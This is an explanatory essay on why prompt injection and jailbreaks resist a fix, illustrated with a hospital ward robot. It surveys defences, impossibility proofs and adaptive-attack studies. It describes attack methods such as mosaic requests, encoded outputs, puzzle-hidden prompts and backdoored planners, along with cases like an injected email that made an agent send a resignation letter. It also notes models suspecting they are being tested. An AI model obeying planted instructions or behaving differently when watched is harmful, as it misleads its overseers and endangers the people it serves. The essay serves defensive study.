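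A simple classifier could tell instructions from data in the modified Llama 3.1 8B without error from the first layer on. A designer evidently can build the distinction into a language model, which weakens one step of David C's argument. But the same model still followed 41.3% of the planted instructions in one of the sets. A database guarantees that a value never becomes part of a command, whereas ASIDE only marks which tokens are data, and the model still has to learn from examples not to obey them.

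The experiments also leave out much of what a robot needs. They cover only a single exchange, with fixed attacks that nobody adapted to the defence. The software must also know in advance which text is instruction and which is data. For the ward robot, this is easy with text from the camera but much harder with speech, because it hears the nurse, the patient and a visitor through the same microphone.

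An earlier, related design adds a learned set of numbers to each data token, but in Zverev and colleagues' tests it did little better than markers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes a design that also feeds each token's rank into the model's later layers, so that the rank information doesn't fade. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists "non-executable data blocks" among the possible next steps, and warns that the labels must change what the model does, not just mark the text.

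Training unmodified models to separate instructions from data has given mixed results when the attacker can see the model's internal numbers. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of up to 70% against two such defences. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a newer method limits two other attacks of this type to success rates of 5.8% and 10.6% on a small model.

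Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this separation a key open problem, "if attainable", and adds that false data can still mislead an agent that obeys no outside instruction. The visitor's notice about beds 12 and 14 is an example of false data that gives no order. A parameterised query has the same limit, since it will store a wrong bed number just as it would the right one.

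### Why jailbreaks need their own explanation

A boundary between instructions and data would not stop a patient from talking a robot into giving his tablets to the patient in the next bed. Patients are supposed to instruct the robot, so the boundary would let his request through. This is a jailbreak, and it works because the model fails to refuse the request.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the explanation that later work still starts from, which it called competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that these two aims conflict. For example, the attacker can surround a harmful request with harmless demands about the form of the reply, because training penalised the model for refusing harmless demands.

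Another cause of jailbreaks is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore be able to carry out a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. This is one reason to doubt that refusals learned in conversation will transfer to a robot.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these two causes as a prominent hypothesis and cautions that researchers still don't fully understand why particular jailbreaks work. It tries to make the explanation more precise by examining which areas of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers evidence for the coverage problem from attacks that succeed by combining techniques the model resists individually.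 If this holds widely, a maker who tests each known technique separately will overestimate how safe the model is.

Guo and colleagues' experiments give a rough measure of the trade-off between helpfulness and refusal. Their training data included examples that penalised needless refusals. When they left these out, the model's safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974 and its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. The maker can choose the balance but can't maximise both, at least with this method. For the ward robot, a needless refusal might mean that a patient doesn't get her medicine.

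Ranking instructions also helps here. If the system prompt contains the maker's safety rules, a harmful request from the user conflicts with higher-ranked text, and a model trained on the ranking should ignore the request. With such rules in place, Guo and colleagues' training reduced GPT-5-Mini's rate of unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%. But this problem has no equivalent of the parameterised query, even in theory, because whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning and the situation, and sorting text by its source can't determine that.

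### The comparison with scams

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion as the NCSC two weeks later. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI had trained a model to attack this agent, and one of the attacks this produced was an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks like this one, but compared prompt injection to online scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away, as phishing emails do) and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

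OpenAI's later *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) builds on this comparison. It reports that successful attacks increasingly resemble plausible office correspondence rather than crude commands, and that filters usually miss them. Its example is a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer accepts that some customers will deceive the worker, and has other software cap the refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the AI agent's position would have, and giving the agent the same ones.

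The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human inattention, trust and hurry, and people can learn to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI built and has to repair. The comparison therefore shifts responsibility towards users, or at least makes the failures seem normal.

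Makers can retrain a model, and the new version reaches every user at once, which weakens the point about learning. But copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Somebody who finds a sentence that works on one ward robot can probably use it on every robot with the same model, whereas a con man who has fooled one nurse has to start again with the next, who may have heard about him. The attacker can also test sentences on his own copy of the model, where nobody notices the failed attempts.

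The point about responsibility is stronger. A nurse who gives out the wrong medicine can explain herself, lose her licence or be more careful afterwards, and the prospect of this affects how she works. None of this applies to a language model, so responsibility has to stay with a person or an organisation. Some suppliers to banks already say so. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's head, Mick McNeil, said no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection.

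OpenAI and the NCSC also disagree about how much smarter models will help. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person does, which makes sense if the problem is gullibility. If the problem is a missing boundary between instructions and data, as David C argues, a smarter model may fall for fewer tricks but never guarantee, as a database can, that data won't be treated as instructions. The advice to limit the damage follows from either view.

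### What laboratories and security bodies said in 2026

Most statements from 2026 agree with the NCSC. At a London security conference in June, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who contributes to the OWASP foundation's work, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. He said that models process everything as one sequence of tokens and no reliable mechanism enforces privileges within it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). OWASP kept the attack at the top of its list of risks in August, though incidents have been few, according to the headline of Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In October Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", according to Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted”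 AI agents carry serious security*. Gallot was referring more broadly to models that pursue results regardless of an organisation's rules, which Microsoft proposes to contain and monitor.

Anthropic has come closest to saying that the problem is solved. Its Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. In the summer, Anthropic's Cat Wu said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", as Willison recorded. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic then tried 720 indirect prompt injections against three of Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. In a separate study, 1,053 paid developers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. This supports OpenAI's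 view that a person is not always the safer choice, although people who approve one routine command after another soon stop reading them.

Even if the 720 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and attackers don't limit themselves to typical attacks. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and suspects that a harmful software package with plausible installation instructions would still get through. He is similarly cautious about a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and never got it to reveal its secret. He thinks the training is making attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

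Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that by his account worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. One of Willison's readers pointed out that the model had not obeyed any instruction from the attacker, and Willison agreed that this wasn't prompt injection in the classic sense. So the attack doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, but the attacker's program still ran. In some runs Claude tried to stop the program and auto mode blocked the attempt.

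Anthropic's result also doesn't contradict David C, since auto mode adds a check around the model but creates no boundary within it. Rehberger advises running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited network access and no accessible passwords. That works for an agent that writes programs, but a ward robot can't be closed off in the same way because it has to work among patients.

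## What the impossibility proofs show and do not show

People who call prompt injection or jailbreaks unavoidable may mean that nobody knows a complete fix today. They may also mean that a particular kind of fix, such as a filter that rewrites prompts, can't exist, or that no fix can exist at all. A hospital thinking of buying the ward robot might respond to the first claim by waiting for a better product, to the second by choosing another kind of protection, and to the third by never letting the model control the arm.

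David C and OpenAI claim that no complete fix is known, and predict that none is coming. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open whether a provable separation of instructions and data is practical. Several theorems go further, but they only rule out certain kinds of fix under stated assumptions. A theorem that ruled out every possible fix would be false, because a robot that answers every prompt with the same harmless sentence is useless but safe from hijacking. A sensible theorem therefore needs a condition for usefulness, and its result depends heavily on how that condition is worded.

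### The defence trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers, which are programs that process a prompt before the model receives it. A wrapper should turn dangerous prompts into harmless ones and leave harmless ones unchanged.

Let X be the set of all prompts. A function f gives each prompt x a danger score f(x), which rises the further the model's response departs from what its maker intended. The operator picks a threshold τ. A prompt is safe if f(x) < τ, unsafe if f(x) > τ, and on the boundary if f(x) = τ. The defence is a function D that replaces each prompt x with a prompt D(x). An operator would like D to have three properties:

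- continuity, so that similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts
- utility preservation, so that D(x) = x for every safe prompt
- completeness, so that f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, whatever it was before.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no defence can have all three if X is connected, f is continuous, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist. "Connected" means that X is in one piece, like an unbroken line. (X must also be a space in which any two different prompts have separate neighbourhoods, which is true of a line.)

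Suppose every prompt is a number from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Utility preservation requires D to leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, so D(0.4) = 0.4, D(0.49) = 0.49 and D(0.499) = 0.499. As x approaches 0.5 from below, so does D(x), and because D is continuous, D(0.5) = 0.5. That prompt keeps a score of exactly 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

The general proof takes the same steps. Since D is continuous, the prompts it leaves unchanged form a closed set, meaning that the set includes its own edge. This set contains every safe prompt, so it also contains the edge of the safe region. Because the space is connected and the safe region is neither empty nor the whole space, some prompt z is on the edge of the safe region but not in it. Its score is exactly τ, and D leaves it unchanged.

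The team checked the whole theory in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, so any doubts should be about the assumptions. No independent critique seems to have appeared yet.

On the line, a defence can avoid the problem by leaving every x below 0.5 unchanged and replacing everything else with 0. It preserves utility and is complete, but it isn't continuous, because D(0.499) = 0.499 while D(0.5) = 0. Bhatt and colleagues give this example themselves. In practice it is a filter that replaces a suspicious request with something harmless.

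They also say that their theorems don't cover blocklists, classifiers that accept or reject, output filters, combinations of defences, human review, better training or new model designs. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions, so the theorems don't cover it. But their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the wrappers the theorem is about.

### How much danger the trilemma leaves

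Even a continuous defence can do well on the line. Let D(x) = x below 0.5 and D(x) = 1 − x from 0.5 upwards. Then 0.6 becomes 0.4, 0.9 becomes 0.1, and only 0.5 itself does not end up below the threshold. To move that prompt below the threshold too, an operator could leave prompts up to 0.4 unchanged and replace each higher x with 0.8 − x, or with 0 if that is negative. No score would then exceed 0.4, but some harmless prompts between 0.4 and 0.5 would also change. Bhatt and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a threshold at which the model's behaviour is still benign, such as a polite refusal.

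One of two stronger theorems limits how far a defence can lower the score of prompts near z. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance and D by at most K, then f(D(x)) is at least τ − LKd, where d is the distance from x to z. In the example on the line, L and K are both 1, so the score of the prompt 0.6 can't fall below 0.4, the score the folding defence gave it.

According to the other theorem, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the danger rises much more steeply towards the unsafe side than it changes along the path on which the defence moves prompts. This condition never holds on a line, because there is only one direction.

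The team tested this theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. They placed prompts on a grid according to how indirectly each prompt asked for something and how strongly it claimed authority, and scored 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe. To meet the theorem's condition, they used a defence that moved each prompt almost at right angles (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which danger falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, and 65 others were also unsafe afterwards. But nobody would choose such a defence. When the team let the defence jump up to eight cells towards safety, no unsafe cells remained. Both defences existed only as movements on the grid, so the test doesn't show that a program could rewrite real prompts this well.

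Real prompts are also discrete, so no continuous path of sentences leads from "take the box to bed 12" to "take the box to bed 14". Bhatt and colleagues answer that a continuous surface can be drawn through any finite number of measured prompts. This is true, but the theorem's boundary prompt may then be a point on the surface that matches no sentence.

They also prove a version for finite sets, which doesn't need continuity. A defence that keeps safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Every filter that issues a standard refusal does this, and Bhatt and colleagues say this is how the defence works. Because the filter's output then no longer shows whether there was an attack, the ward robot should log the original text before the filter changes it.

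The trilemma rules out one kind of fix, a smooth rewriter that leaves every harmless prompt unchanged. The hospital can still use a filter that refuses some prompts.

### How a rare behaviour becomes a likely one

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) deals with jailbreaks. According to its abstract, if a model has any finite probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. The theorem itself requires stronger assumptions.

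"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, as if a badly behaved source had written a share α of the text and a well-behaved source the rest. Safety training makes α very small. But a language model continues whatever text it receives, and each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the bad source makes a badly behaved continuation more likely. If such a sentence is typically e^β times as probable under the bad source as under the good one, then n of them multiply the odds that the bad source wrote the text by e^(βn). Because the odds grow exponentially with n, an attacker can overcome a tiny α with a few sentences.

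A prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences, where α is the bad source's starting weight, is enough to bring the model's average behaviour score within ε of the bad source's score, or below it. Scores run from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough if log 1/α is 18, a starting weight of one in 66 million. Seven are enough if it is 30, or one in ten trillion.

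To test this, they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the undesirable side of agreeableness, then prompted the ordinary chat version with sentences the copy wrote. The chat version stopped behaving well within a few sentences, and the default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The retrained copy was only a stand-in for the bad source, since nobody knows how to extract the real one from a model.

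The proof assumes that the bad source stays bad on average after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good source however long the text gets. Any model can be split mathematically into two sources, but not always into two that meet these conditions. The theorem therefore may not apply to a behaviour even if the behaviour has a positive probability.

The theorem also gives each sentence a fixed behaviour score, which doesn't fit a robot with a small set of actions. "Hand box 7 to bed 12" may be right in the morning and dangerous in the afternoon, after the patient has moved. If the robot's software accepts only calls from a list, the robot can't do anything off the list, and the theorem doesn't change that. But a call to deliver to the wrong bed has the same form as a call to deliver to the right one, so the list allows both.

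Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out a fix that only makes bad behaviour rarer. Even if tests of the ward robot show that ordinary requests lead to a wrong delivery only once in 66 million cases, that rate is a very poor guide to how many sentences an attacker would need. Having the model produce many answers and picking the best one doesn't help much either. With 100 answers, the formula adds log 100, or 4.6, inside the brackets, which is less than one extra sentence if β is 5.

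Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might serve as a guardrail. This wouldn't guarantee protection, because their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack, and shorter attacks may also work.

### Judging an output by its meaning

A developer can try to catch bad outputs instead of preventing them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a checker can't do this reliably by judging what an output means.

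Glukhov and colleagues' main theorem concerns a user who asks the model to write its answer in a code, for example by shifting every letter three places. They reason that a forbidden text stays forbidden in code if the person receiving it can decode it. But for any harmless-looking text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. A checker who doesn't know which code the user chose must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

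The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the recipient can undo it. The second assumption fails for movements, because decoding a harmless movement doesn't make it harmful. If the robot puts a box of penicillin on the table at bed 12, the box is there whatever code the attacker had in mind.

The theorem does apply to information. A robot that can speak or send pictures could pass on a patient's record in a form that the checker doesn't recognise. Glukhov and colleagues show that two permitted outputs are enough to leak any text one bit at a time, so in principle a robot that could only turn left or right could transmit the record, though very slowly.

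They also use Rice's theorem, according to which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So if a model's output is itself a program, no checker can judge every output correctly. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. This limit matters for setups like the robot dog for which Claude wrote the control programs, but much less for the ward robot, because its planner picks from five prepared skills and a checker can compare each call with a table.

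The argument that applies best to robots concerns what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. An attacker splits a harmful request into harmless pieces and combines the results himself. To get a program that steals passwords, he might ask in separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download a file, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Glukhov and colleagues point out in a footnote that Isaac Asimov described the same trick with robots, where several robots each do something that seems innocent to them and together poison a human.

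On the ward, someone could tell the robot to put the small box on the blue tray, and later to take the blue tray to bed 12. If the checker compares medicine deliveries with the prescriptions but treats the tray as a meal, both steps pass and the patient gets the penicillin. Software that tracked what was on each tray could detect this. Glukhov and colleagues didn't analyse checks that combine several sources of information. They say their strict result about outputs would not apply to such checks, but that mosaic prompts would still be a problem.

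An operator could in principle check every sequence of calls in advance, but a robot with 200 possible calls has 40,000 sequences of two calls and 320 billion of five.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Developers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some models, no such filter on prompts can work.

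The proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are calculations that take a long time unless you know a secret. You start with a number r and square it t times, after each squaring keeping only the remainder from dividing by n, a product of two primes. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the secret, that 77 = 7 × 11, can skip most of this by dividing 2^10 = 1024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeping the remainder 4, and calculating 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, n and t are so large that the shortcut is vastly faster.

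In the proof, the attacker makes up a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. An ordinary text generator picks each word partly at random, and the attacker uses these digits in place of the random choices. The resulting text reads like an innocent prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

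The proof depends on standard but unproven assumptions of cryptography, and on a model built to do this decoding. Ball and colleagues admit that the model may seem contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 attack on the digital currency Ethereum, which cost over 60 million dollars.

For an ordinary model, an attacker would have to put the decoding instructions in the prompt, where the filter could find them. The theorem is therefore narrower than Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), and the article's summary, which says that systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe".

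The attack also needs a long input. A puzzle that nobody can break today needs an n of about 2,000 bits, while a sign of ten tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most about 170 bits. A short note on a meal tray therefore couldn't hold such a puzzle, but a long email or web page could.

A hospital might face a model that cooperates with an attacker if it bought the model from a supplier who had tampered with it. Al Nahian and colleagues built simple examples of such models, planners with hidden triggers. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing time than the model can't recognise the attacker's prompts. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions for this case. A hospital therefore can't make a model from an untrustworthy source safe by filtering its prompts.

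Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem applies when it is hard to tell whether an output is harmful. They say output filters are trivial to build when this is easy to tell.

It is often easy to check whether a robot's action is harmful. Software can check whether the robot is driving faster than 1.2 metres per second, or whether a box is on the prescription list for bed 12. It is harder to tell whether a cup of tea is too hot to put down on a blanket, and a camera may not be enough. Despite the impossibility proofs, it still makes sense to check the robot's actions rather than its prompts wherever the harm can be measured, though these checks also have gaps.

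### Two proofs with gaps

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* claims a more general result. Its requirement is that a model's decisions about refusing and using tools depend only on what an outsider's text means, not on how it is worded or encoded. Its proof combines three points.

A filter inside the model can't always tell from the internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. Its smallest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far apart the numbers for trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If TV is 0.9, the best possible filter is wrong 5% of the time. Untrusted text also enters the same calculation that produces the model's decisions, and training can cover only a finite number of the endless ways to word a request.

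So training alone can't guarantee the right decision for every wording. But the proof's last step, that the model must get some wording wrong, doesn't follow. For example, a model that never used a tool would treat all wordings alike, even though its training covered only a few.

The paper's own experiment also found no wrong decisions. The researchers tried five kinds of injection on two small models, and both models refused all the harmful requests. The injections changed only the length and wording of the replies.

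The paper's theorem does not cover models with a fixed internal separation between trusted and untrusted text, or systems in which software outside the model decides which tools the model may use. The paper counts ASIDE, the rotated embeddings that Zverev and colleagues built, as an early example of such a separation. The ASIDE models still followed many planted instructions, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still be easy to hijack.

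*Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) gives a much shorter argument, meant to prove that some models have no reliable jailbreak detector. It starts with the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, where power includes good behaviour. If that model had a reliable detector, attaching the detector to it would produce a more powerful model, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the most powerful.

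But if the detector is perfect, the new model can't be jailbroken. The first model was only assumed to be the most powerful of those that can be, so there is no contradiction. The argument works if the first model is the most powerful of all models, jailbreakable or not. But then it assumes that the best possible model can be jailbroken, which is close to what it was supposed to prove, so it gives the hospital no reason to give up on detectors.

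### Guarantees against small changes

Some theorems also give positive guarantees for defences. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and combines the model's responses. It relies on the fact that some jailbreaks stop working after small changes. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, and that the success rate of attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper assumes only that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, which gives a weaker but more believable guarantee.

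*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that removes random parts of the user's text from each copy of a prompt and keeps the prompt's fixed parts. On Llama 3 models, this reduced the success rate of one family of automatic attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The defense's guarantee covers every variant of a prompt within a certain number of changes.

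A simplified example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, each copy keeps a random 20 of them, and the model refuses every copy. If an attacker changes three tokens, about 51% of the copies contain none of the changed tokens, so the model still refuses those and the majority vote doesn't change. If he changes four, only 40% of the copies are unaffected, and the guarantee no longer holds.

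A visitor who tapes up a notice adds whole sentences, far more than three tokens. When the robot should act on a request rather than refuse it, a small change can matter a lot. "Take the box to bed 12" differs from "take the box to bed 14" by a single token, and a planner whose output stayed the same after every such change would take the box to the same bed both times.

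## How defences have held up against determined attackers

The guarantees for defences like SmoothLLM hold only if the attacker changes no more than a few words. Beyond that, only experiments can show how well a defence works, and the results depend heavily on the attacker. Many developers run a fixed list of known attacks against their defence and count the successes. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and keeps changing the attack until it works, so a defence that stops the known attacks often fails against an adaptive one.

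### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team mainly used programs that revise an attack after each failure, and it also recruited people to attack many of the defences.

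Three of the defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests. In tests of the first two on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, a fixed attack succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded at least 95% of the time with three of the four models. Two kinds of automated attack succeeded against RPO 96% and 98% of the time.

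Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks, much as OpenAI trained its models to rank their sources. Fixed attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attack 96%. The adaptive attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training helped there only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack they generated. OpenAI's newer training generates new attacks in this way.

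Four defences (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters. Each uses a separate classifier to label text as safe or unsafe, and the system blocks whatever it labels unsafe. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard 71% of the time and past each of the others more than 90% of the time. The attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker often wouldn't.

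The defences Data Sentinel and MELON rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to, the system flags the text as containing an instruction. MELON runs the main model again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. In tests, attackers could redirect a model protected by Data Sentinel about as well as an unprotected one. Against MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

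For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper gives comparable figures for seven of the defences:

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
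| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The median leaves out scenarios that the attack didn't break within 800 tries. PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack, but it cut the number of legitimate tasks the model completed by about half. The defences that barely reduced the number of completed tasks stopped almost no attacks.

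Attack success also depended on the model. The fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with spotlighting. The team expects a larger budget to raise these rates.

Over 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both the people and the attacking program attempted, the program broke 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario, while the people together broke all of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The crowd therefore probably won because many people had different ideas and some of them tried very hard.

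Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0 and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Some success rates were higher with a defence than without one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. This difference is more likely due to who tried each challenge and for how long than to the filter, so small differences between these rates mean very little.

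Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the model settles its plan before it receives any untrusted content, because the design of those systems would have made their attacks fail in most scenarios. They tested only whether each defence could withstand an attacker with plenty of computing power, and didn't try to measure how hard it was to break.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Researchers often design a defence using published attacks, then test it on the same attacks or similar ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with ordinary machine learning, where a model that has learned its examples too closely may still be partly useful. A partly useful defence may not hinder an attacker at all, because he looks for exactly the inputs that the examples missed.

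A good score against a list of known jailbreaks can mean little. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping someone build a bomb. They tested seven commercial models, three versions of a model that they had retrained on 3,725 known attacks, five existing filters and a filter of their own. A list of 321 published jailbreaks failed against all the commercial models except two versions of GPT-3.5, but every defence failed against at least one kind of attack.

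The team's own filter stopped 320 of the 321 jailbreaks on the list, or 99.7%. When the team invited the public to break the filter, people found six viable attacks in over 3,000 attempts, and the team used these to improve it. The one jailbreak on the list that got through kept working every time, so despite the high block rate, the filter gives no protection against anyone who knows that jailbreak.

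Of the five other filters, the one using the most capable model withstood three kinds of attack but failed completely against a fourth, prompt injection. Wang and colleagues concluded that greater capability had introduced a new vulnerability.

A long list may also hold little variety, as with the reworded attacks that Help Net Security described.

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists no successes in 200 injection attempts in a coding environment. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes coding results for Opus 4.8, a model between the two. With extended reasoning, 7.03% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacks had improved, and in both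 cases the February result was a poor predictor of later ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score near the maximum on common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker by having it compete against models that defend themselves. Anthropic dropped one outside benchmark for the same reason, and cites Nasr and colleagues' warning about fixed lists of attacks.

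Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, is still a list of 1,130 attacks that worked on a range of models in a public contest. The security company Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI companies. The attacks are hard to resist, but nobody wrote them against Opus 5. Anthropic's coding test does use an attacking program that learns, but the program learned on earlier models before the testers used it on Opus 5.

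A further problem with all such tests is that models may suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### A hundred attempts at one per cent

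PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. Repetition is the main reason. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 9.6% after 10 attempts, about 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If the chance per attempt falls to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance overall. This tenfold improvement greatly reduces the risk from someone who gets 20 attempts, but barely reduces it from someone who gets 10,000.

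Independence means that the result of one attempt tells you nothing about the next. The published figures allow a check of this assumption, because some of them give the success rate both for one attempt and for many:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
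| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

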